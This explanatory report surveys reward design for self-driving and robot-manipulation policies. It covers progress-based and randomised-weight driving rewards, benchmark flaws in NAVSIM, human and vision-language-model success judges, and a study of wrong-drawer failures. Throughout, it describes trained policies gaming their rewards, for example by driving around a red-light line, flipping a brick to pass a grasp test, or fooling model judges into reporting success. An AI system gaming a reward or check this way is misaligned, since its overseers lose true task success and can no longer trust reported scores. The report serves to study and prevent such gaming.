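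He and Dragan tested their method on a simplified task in which a car has to merge into another lane among other vehicles and obstacles. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found harder situations and improved the car's behaviour on unseen ones faster. But it can only propose situations that its simulator or collection of driving data contains. He and Dragan warn that a car may still fail in unexpected ways if real roads differ too much from these situations.

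Someone also has to judge the trajectories. Ranking a crash below a parked car is easy, but a person watching a recording of the ride to the station can't feel how hard the taxi braked. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead the designer if people state preferences that don't match what they believe. It would then give a high score to a reward function that reproduces the mistake.

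## What driving policies do with the rewards they are given

Checking a reward function on paper catches many faults, but others appear only after a policy has trained on it for a long time. Since 2025, several research groups have trained driving policies on hundreds of millions of simulated steps or more, then examined how the policies drove. Their rewards range from progress with a few penalties to a sum of nine weighted terms.

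### Progress as the only source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues built the CaRL reward around progress along the route. At step t, the car receives

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each soft penalty p covers one rule, such as the speed limit, and equals 1 if the car follows the rule and less if it doesn't. A major fault such as a collision ends the episode, and the car earns no more reward. T is an extra deduction when the episode ends, equal to 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else.

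Suppose the taxi covers 60% of its route without fault and another 10% while speeding, which has a penalty factor of 0.5, and then hits a van. Its return is 60 + 5 − 1 = 64.

Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles. The total reward has to be finite, so that no behaviour can earn points indefinitely. The reward should specify what the car has to achieve, but not how. The policy with the highest return should also get the best possible score on the benchmark.

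Roach, the many-term reward used for comparison, violates the first two principles. It gives a reward at every step for driving at a desired speed, and at a red light the desired speed is zero. A car stopped at a red light therefore collects the full speed reward at no risk of a collision. In the CARLA simulator, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In most runs the policy later stopped doing this, but one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, and accelerated to 5 after passing it.

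Roach also ends the episode if the car strays 3.5 metres from the lane chosen by a route-planning program. The program decides in advance where the car will change lanes, so the car has to stop and wait if another vehicle is in the way. The Roach policy often collided with the other vehicle instead of stopping.

Roach's reward led to a higher driving score than CaRL's when training updates were small, but with larger updates Roach's score fell sharply while CaRL's improved. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger updates reduce the random variation that helps a policy escape a mediocre habit. Once they gave the car a wider view of the road, the CaRL policy scored 31 after 10 million training steps and 64 after 300 million. A planner made of hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it received information about upcoming hazards that no real car would have. It also drove more slowly,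 averaging 12.5 km/h compared with the CaRL policy's 16.4.

CaRL's reward would fail Knox's comparison of a crash with a parked car, because a crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty T small so that a policy that still crashes often can gain something by setting out. A crash therefore loses points mainly because the car can make no further progress. The policy loses 91 points if it crashes after a tenth of the route but only 2 if it crashes with 1% left, though a passenger would be unlikely to consider the later crash so much less serious. The third principle doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the best policy, which never crashes.

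They had to change the design when they moved it to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. Each simulation there lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that had finished had nothing more to gain by driving safely. They therefore added a constant bonus for every step. A parked car earns this bonus too, but the 15-second length limits the total, and the car can earn more by making progress.

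A driving reward has to include progress. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system whose reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. If other traffic brakes for obstacles, the best policy under this reward is to never move. The system learned to drive only because its developers also trained it to imitate people, and because the other cars replayed recorded drives and so would have hit a stationary car.

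Comfort is a weak point of CaRL. Jaeger and colleagues had no human data on what feels comfortable in the simulated vehicles, so they set wide comfort limits and acknowledge that the ride might be unpleasant in a real car.

### Training on many sets of weights at once

Jaeger and colleagues tried to avoid trade-offs between terms. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, kept the trade-offs and varied them at random. Their system, GigaFlow, adds up nine terms:

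R = goals + collisions + leaving the road + comfort + lane position + speed + reversing + red lights + time

Each term has its own weight or weights, and most of these differ from one road user to the next.

GigaFlow trains by *self-play*: copies of one policy control everyone on the road. Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and the policy learns from all their experience. At the start of each episode, every road user gets a new set of reward weights, which its copy of the policy receives as an input. A driver with a low weight on collisions takes more risks, one with a low weight on red lights may run them, and a very small number drive against the traffic. Drivers can't see each other's weights, so each has to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

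With *reward conditioning*, an operator can enter a set of reward weights after training and get the matching style of driving without retraining. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses the same property for repairs, going back to a moment before one of the policy's failures and trying again with different weights.

The GigaFlow policy trained without seeing any human driving, covering 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It then beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks, although each of those systems was specialized for its own benchmark. In another test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car reward weights that put safety first, and a car averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The comparison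 favours the policy because the simulated cars shared their roads only with other careful copies of it and received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images.

Even with randomised weights, the designers had to consider how rewards add up over time. Suppose a goal beyond a red light is worth 1 point, running the light carries a penalty of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99 for each step of 0.3 seconds. Running the light yields about 0.5. Waiting 10 seconds yields 0.72, so waiting is better, but waiting a minute yields only 0.13, so running the light is better. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds and switched off the penalty for elapsed time while a car stands still. They report that the trained policy also waited at the much longer lights in some benchmarks. Because the 10-second limit is part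 of the simulator rather than the reward, anyone who reuses the reward in a simulator with ordinary traffic lights may get cars that run them.

The approach also needs more training experience, since the network has to learn many ways of driving and the operator will use only a few. Jaeger and colleagues report that their best policy scored 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth as many training steps as GigaFlow's, which scored 93.8. The two needed similar amounts of computing because GigaFlow's simulator is much faster.

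### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GigaFlow's method on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a trained policy. Their reward has eight terms, and they drew most of the weights at random for each car.

| What the car does | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
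| Reaches a waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
| Hits another vehicle at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses the stop line of a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Keeps near the lane centre | a little per step, negative if far away | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
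| Points along the lane | a little per step, negative if facing backwards | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moves along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | fixed |

Even at the highest weight, the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 points, the same as the reward for eight waypoints. Since waypoints are about five seconds apart, about forty seconds of ordinary driving offsets the penalty, not counting the reward the car loses because its run ends at the collision.

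On CARLA's test routes, the two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30, while GigaFlow's had 93. The reward is probably only part of the reason for the gap, because the two policies' networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and had never been trained on CARLA's maps.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the policies and found that about 16% were reward hacking. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it crosses the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so in these cases the cars used that lane to drive around the line and went through the junction on red without a penalty.

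The other 84% or so arose because the training reward and the CARLA benchmark define running a red light differently. In training, a car broke the rule if it touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The policy was never penalized for this in training, so the count of violations alone would have given a misleading picture of what it had learned.

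GigaFlow's policy ran very few red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe its lights and penalties worked in much the same way. They do not explain the difference.

Sisask and colleagues set no penalty for crossing stop or give-way lines, because they didn't want cars to stop at an empty junction. The Tartu map stores both signs as the same kind of line, and give-way signs are much more common in the city. They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

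The researchers also tested whether the policy had learned priority rules. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another came from a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The reward penalises collisions but contains nothing about priority, and two cars can avoid a collision whichever of them waits. Two copies of the same policy can coordinate without a priority rule, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to stop.

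At crossings, the car stopped in 39% of scenes where a pedestrian stood waiting. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of scenes it drove across in front of them.

Randomising the weights changed how the cars drove, but only over part of the range. Cars with a very low weight on hitting the road edge hit it more often, but above 0.25 a higher weight made no difference. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, and the other car's weight hardly mattered.

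Sisask and colleagues propose closing the loophole at traffic lights with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. Giving way is harder to reward, because they have not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car yielded at a line. They suggest learning it from human driving instead.

### Traffic made of copies

What a policy learns depends on the traffic it meets as well as on its reward, so a more complete reward would not have solved every problem in Tartu. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, using a set of tests called BehaviorBench. They trained policies by self-play on two rewards. The simple one covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one added terms for comfort, lane position and other aspects of driving style.

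Each policy trained for 100 billion steps, summed across all the cars in the simulation. When the simple-reward policy drove among copies of itself, the rate of collisions caused by the tested car fell almost to zero. The rate was about ten times as high among cars that used a standard set of rules to follow their lanes and keep their distance, and it didn't improve steadily with further training. The complex reward led to the same pattern, with an even larger gap.

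Both rewards handled collisions correctly. But a policy's average return depends on the other drivers as well as the reward, and in self-play those drivers brake and yield in the ways the policy has learned to rely on. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that such policies can also adopt conventions that work well but are alien to human drivers.

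On 1,000 difficult scenes, the simple-reward policy scored 59 out of 100 when driving among copies of itself, 45 among the rule-based cars and 37 among cars that replayed recorded human drives. Replayed cars can't react to anything, so the last test is partly unfair. The simple reward left out comfort and, as expected, the policy did poorly on it, scoring 39 for comfort in nuPlan's standard test, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner.

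Randomised weights should help with unfamiliar traffic, because they make the copies differ. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GigaFlow with narrowing the gap this way, but note that it took an enormous amount of training and that the designer now has to choose a range for every weight. When they set the weights for a cautious driver, the ride unexpectedly had many more comfort violations than with weights for a normal driver. A low speed limit made the car slow down often, and a wide safety margin made it adjust its speed constantly.

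It isn't clear how much self-play contributes apart from the varied traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-based vehicles and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

Distelzweig and colleagues got better results by combining the simple-reward policy with a rule-based planner. The planner proposes 15 trajectories and normally follows the best one. The learned policy takes over only if all 15 score zero because they would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. In the difficult scenes, where the other cars were rule-based, the combination scored 57, compared with 45 for the policy alone and 24 for the planner alone.

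PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving trucks, says it trains its system through self-play. Before the system carries out a trajectory proposed by the learned policy, a separate safety layer checks the candidates for collisions and other basic constraints. The most important limits then don't depend on a weight in the reward, although somebody still has to write the checks.

### When the test score becomes the reward

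If a benchmark already computes a score for good driving, a designer can save work by training on it. This has happened with NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives. A planner sees one moment of a real drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then works out what would have happened. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the score of the first version as

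PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC falls if the car causes a collision and DAC falls if it leaves the drivable area, and either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks on everything else scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92.

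The formula contains nothing about traffic lights. A test that uses it doesn't measure whether a car obeys them, and a policy trained with it as a reward is penalized for running a red light only when that leads to a collision or a close call. NAVSIM's second version adds factors for traffic lights and for driving on the correct side of the road. *FPD-Drive* (2026) explains that a car can travel up to two metres the wrong way without penalty, that two to six metres halve the score, and that anything beyond six reduces it to zero.

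Other benchmarks score driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that in CARLA, running a red light is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, the score ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a light can raise the score. A policy trained on either score would learn to treat red lights as that benchmark scores them.

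Several teams have trained on NAVSIM's score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes DrivoR, a planner that proposes several paths and picks the one it expects to score best. Its developers used the benchmark's own weights in training, and DrivoR comes close to the human score. The system in *DriveFine* (2026) learns first from examples and then by reinforcement learning inside NAVSIM. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to construct its reward and to evaluate the result. By November 2026, the best systems scored above 90 on the first version of NAVSIM, which *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes as largely saturated. The paper also notes that this version never tests whether a car can recover after drifting off course.

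A rising score means less once the score is also the training target (Goodhart's law). Two audits from August 2026 checked NAVSIM's score for flaws by testing planners that couldn't see the traffic.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, used a planner that receives only its own speed and drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. Over 12,146 scenes scored with NAVSIM's second version, the planner got 79.6 out of 100, while the recorded human drivers got 74.0.

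The cause was a numerical fault combined with one of NAVSIM's scoring rules. Before scoring a path, the program estimates the car's speed and steering along it. With one combination of software versions, this calculation became unstable, and both the planner's simulated path and the human driver's ended up kilometres from the road. NAVSIM does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke, which makes sense if the driver had a good reason to cross a line. But here the human path failed the road and lane checks in almost every scene, so every planner passed them. A policy trained on this score would have had almost no incentive to stay on the road.

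When Wei and colleagues ran the same scoring program with other software versions on 450 scenes, the human drivers scored 98.8 and the blind planner 12.5. They showed the fault in only one set-up. Because published papers rarely list the relevant versions, Wei and colleagues couldn't determine how often the fault had affected reported results.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing current traffic, a weakness that doesn't depend on a software fault. They replaced the camera images in the planner DrivoR with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same place. The memories could indicate the shape of the road and whether traffic there was usually heavy, but not whether a car was in front of the planner's vehicle now. On NAVSIM's first version, DrivoR scored 91.1 with memories alone, compared with 93.7 with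 cameras and 72.9 with neither. The human drivers scored 94.8.

The planner managed this partly because each test lasts only four seconds and it is given the car's initial speed and acceleration. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner could continue to brake. It also drove more cautiously where traffic was likely to be dense, so it made less progress but avoided collisions. The same approach led to much larger losses on Bench2Drive, a benchmark with longer routes where the planner has to keep responding to events.

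The score of 91.1 suggests that the benchmark contains too few situations in which the current traffic matters. If the benchmark score were used as a reward, a planner that already knows the roads would gain only 2.6 points by using its cameras. Wei and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of blind planners alongside those of real ones. A designer can run the same check on a training reward. If a policy that can't see other vehicles earns almost as much as one that can, the designer needs to change the training scenes or the reward before the car can learn much about traffic.

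## Deciding when a manipulation robot has finished the job

Unlike a simulated robot arm, a real one has no record of where every object is. Somebody has to turn the signals from its cameras and joints into a judgment about whether the drawer is open or the shirt is folded.

In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that estimating how far a task has advanced is harder than detecting success, because a single image often doesn't contain enough information to tell. A shirt lying flat on a table may be ready for folding, or the robot may have just unfolded it by mistake. Progress also depends on the instruction, since a closed drawer is the end of one task and the start of another.

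### Stacking bricks in a simulator

Even with perfect information about the scene, it is easy to write a faulty test for success. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the simulator supplied the exact position and orientation of both bricks. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the policy never learned the whole task. They therefore added rewards for the earlier stages:

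| Stage | Test | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The policy learned to stack from the ordinary starting position only when the reward also included two smoother terms. One rose to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place. The trained policies then succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

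Several earlier versions of the reward went wrong. The test for grasping relies on the assumption that a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. One version calculated this reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the policy learned to flip the brick over. Flipping raises the underside while the brick stays on the table, so a height measured there can pass the test without a grasp.

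In another version, the arm picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the grasping reward didn't depend on whether the brick could then be stacked. Some policies also held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. An arm that holds the brick up earns 0.25 points per step, or 25 points over 100 steps. If it lowers the brick, it loses that reward until the bricks are stacked. A learner that has never stacked them has experienced only the loss from lowering the brick.

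Popov and colleagues note that locating the bricks on a real table would require extra equipment. On a real robot, the reward is therefore subject to measurement errors as well as these errors in how success is defined.

### Extra sensors and trained classifiers

One solution is to install the missing sensor, as Ibarz and colleagues did when they attached a motion sensor to a door. This works in a laboratory with one door, but in a home the robot would need a sensor on every drawer, cup and sock. Cheaper substitutes use the camera, for example by tracking coloured pixels in part of the image to detect when an object is in place. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as fragile. A change in the lighting or a person's red sleeve might break one.

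A designer can also train a classifier on examples of success and failure. The classifier can pick up visual signs that nobody could write down as a rule, but it needs both successes and failures, usually new ones for each task, and a simulator or a person has to label them.

### One human verdict per attempt

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, relied on people for the verdict and kept the rest of the reward as simple as possible. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Their system, also called π∗0.6, is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and produces arm movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so it often succeeded before reinforcement learning on a task began. The reward at step t of an attempt that lasts T steps is

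- 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded,
- −C if t = T and the attempt failed, where C is a large constant,
- −1 at every other step.

The return of a successful attempt is therefore roughly minus the number of steps it took, and a failed attempt loses a further C. The formula has no terms for coffee, cardboard or sleeves, so it works for every task.

The failure penalty C determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a failure. Suppose a careful policy takes 6,000 steps and always succeeds, while a hasty one takes 4,000 and fails once in twenty attempts. The careful policy's return is −6,000 and the hasty one's averages −4,000 − 0.05C, so the careful policy scores better only if C is above 40,000. Amin and colleagues require only that C be large enough to give failed attempts low returns.

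The labels define success. The version of *π∗0.6* published the following year (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators judged each attempt on several criteria, such as the quality of a fold, or damage to a box and the stability of the stack. The researchers then combined these judgements into a single yes-or-no label.

A single judgment of success or failure gives little information about which of several thousand movements caused the outcome. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a blog post about the project, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle, it may struggle much later to insert it, even though the mistake was in the grip.

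To find such mistakes, Amin and colleagues train a second network, the *value function*, to predict the rest of the return from the current camera images and the instruction. If the attempt is going well, the prediction is about minus the number of steps left, and if it is likely to fail, the prediction is much lower. Each action then gets an *advantage*, calculated over the next 50 steps:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value now

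Suppose the value is −3,000 as the robot reaches for the portafilter. After a good grip, the value 50 steps later is −2,900, so the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50. After a crooked grip, the value drops to −3,400, and the advantage is −50 − 3,400 + 3,000 = −450. The crooked grip therefore gets a negative advantage before the insertion fails. The change in value has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the learned value as the potential.

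The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that says whether its advantage is positive or negative. When the policy controls the robot, it is always given the label "positive". For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold for a positive label so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts qualified. They always labeled a human operator's corrections as positive because they assumed that experts correct well.

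This practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for the most varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only to imitate demonstrations of the task. The success rate passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which was measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The success rate for T-shirts and shorts was already near the maximum, so most of the gain there was in speed, with 50% more successes per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts. For box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, and in a factory it assembled 59 boxes for chocolates.

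A policy's behaviour depends heavily on how annotators define success. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues tightened the definition for a T-shirt, so that the collar had to be centred and facing up. They started each attempt from a layout in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The reward formula stayed the same, and only the annotators' rule changed. A fault that the annotators don't look for has no effect on the reward, so a policy could learn to leave a stain on the underside of the shirt if that saved time.

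People still label the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes take over the controls. The two rounds of box assembly used 1,920 attempts, 720 of them with human interventions. A company would have to repeat some of this work for each new task, which explains the interest in using a model to label attempts as successes or failures.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both video and text, so a designer can show it a recording and ask whether the robot followed the instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot. Each model scored whole attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete), and its scores were compared with correct scores that people had checked. No model did well on every task.

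They also trained two models. Public collections of robot data consist mostly of successes, so they created examples of failure by replacing a successful video's instruction with one the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the end. The two models ranked first and fourth of the 22, ahead of much larger ones. On a real robot, policies trained on scores from the bigger of the two, RoboReward-8B, succeeded more often than policies trained on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics, though human rewards still worked better.

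Lee and colleagues had earlier used three simulated tasks to study what makes a learned reward useful. Policies learned much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure than from one that predicted progress, although an exact success signal from the simulator worked well. The researchers then saved copies of a progress model at different points in its training, measured each copy's average error, and trained policies on its scores. More accurate copies produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

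In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal, only a model's running estimate of progress. The robots succeeded at least half the time on 7 of 40 tasks when GPT-5 supplied the reward, on 5 with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a smaller model trained for this purpose. SOLE-R1 describes in words what has changed in the scene before it estimates progress.

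Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's estimates of the robot's progress with its actual success. When training with rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini failed, the cause was mostly reward hacking, with high estimated progress and almost no actual success. When training with SOLE-R1 failed, estimated progress was usually low. The reward was then too flat or noisy to learn from, but the policy had not learned to inflate it.

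Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Reports of success that the images contradicted accounted for 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. For example, the general models treated a gripper near an object as a grasp, or a blocked view of the object as a lift. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as the release of a latch. Part of its resistance to hacking came from training on realistic failures. When they left out those failures and kept only successful videos with some segments reversed, hacking became more common.

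GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But training reinforces behavior that earns reward through the remaining mistakes, so a low error rate on ordinary videos gives little protection against them.

Gumbsch and colleagues saw the same pattern with a yes-or-no question. Their model often labeled the task a success too early, sometimes as soon as the robot picked up the part it was supposed to assemble. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

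They reduced these errors by rewording the question. Their method cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at each successive step, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps a wording if it improves

score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

The weight is small because a false success does much more harm than a missed one. But the small weight also lets a wording that makes the model always answer "no" score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Once the search found such a wording, it rarely recovered, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

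Another approach is to withhold the reward when the model's confidence is low. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares short clips of an attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. The robot earns a reward only if its latest clip matches a later point in the demonstration than any earlier clip did, and the model's confidence in the match is high. In one pair of cloth-folding videos, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. With Robometer, another reward model (Liang and colleagues, 2026), it earned 88% as much under the same counting rule. When Yang and colleagues removed the confidence test from RARM, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one.

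One pair of videos isn't enough to show how often this happens, but the method also helped on real robots. After 30 practice attempts at passing an object from one arm to the other, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with this reward and in 5 of 30 with a plain reward for success.

### The wrong drawer

A developer who also tracked true success would have noticed all these failures, but could miss one that *CriticHack* describes. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the drawer above it stood partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. They took these counts from the simulator's record of the scene, which the reward model never received.

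The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers trained it on scores from Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Both rose in each of five training runs. Training on the simulator's measure of completion instead raised successes by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures.

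The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each row of the table. The last row shows the results of a repair, explained below.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
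| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real robot, training on Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. The 14-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's measure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Success rose in both settings, so a developer who tracked only success would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

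Robometer's published training method has the same weakness. It ends an attempt as soon as the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

### How a good average hid the error

Before training, a careful developer would probably have tested whether Robometer could distinguish success from failure. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Robometer, this was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

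The overall figure is a weighted average. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and successes outranked those about 91% of the time:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

The easy comparisons therefore hid Robometer's errors on the hard ones. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

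The same easy failures explain why training made both outcomes more common. Fine-tuning usually limits how far a policy may move from its starting behaviour, by subtracting a penalty of strength β for the difference (a measure called KL divergence). The policy that best balances the reward and this penalty changes the share of each outcome in a simple way:

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

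Suppose successes start with a 17% share of attempts, wrong-drawer failures 14% and other failures 69%, with illustrative scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 and β = 0.5. Weighting by exp(score/β) multiplies the first two shares by exp(1.2) = 3.32 and the third by exp(0.4) = 1.49, which gives 0.564, 0.465 and 1.029. Dividing by their total of 2.058 gives new shares of 27%, 23% and 50%. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow, while the share of attempts that achieved little shrinks.

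When training optimises the score only weakly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall, so the formula predicts that both will become more common. It predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because it can only reweight existing behaviour, whereas real training also creates new behaviour.

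A smaller β makes training optimize the score more strongly. The table continues the example and adds a case in which wrong-drawer failures score 0.7, slightly more than successes.

| Score for the wrong drawer | β | Successes | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 30% | 68% | 2% |
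| 0.7 | 0.05 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Success falls below its starting level of 17% only in the last row, where the wrong drawer accounts for six attempts in seven. A developer who waits for success to fall gets the warning very late, and gets none if the two outcomes score the same. The researchers did see success fall in two runs of a more restricted kind of training, in which wrong-drawer failures came to dominate.

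### A check before training, and a repair

The rule about averages needs only the starting policy, so a developer can apply it before any training. The developer runs that policy a few hundred times, sorts the attempts by outcome, scores them with the reward model, and compares the average score of each bad outcome with that of the outcomes it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On real hardware, a person could sort that many videos by hand. The check was right in all nine cases where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

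In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a similar cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced correct ones, and the relevant comparison was with the scores of successes rather than of all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With the wrong cube in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. This comparison predicted that training would favor wrong stacks, and training raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the two cubes swapped, training on the same reward model eliminated wrong stacks and raised success above 80%, so a developer who had tested only this layout would have approved the reward.

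The repair removes the credit a robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the final scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders new images for Robometer to score. This reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then worked about as well as it did with the simulator's own measure. In the cube layout that had gone wrong, the robot stopped building wrong stacks and success rose from 19% to 82%.

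Several simpler remedies failed. Gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also penalised successes, because the robot often nudged the neighbouring drawers. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the upper drawer still left wrong-drawer failures ranked above successes.

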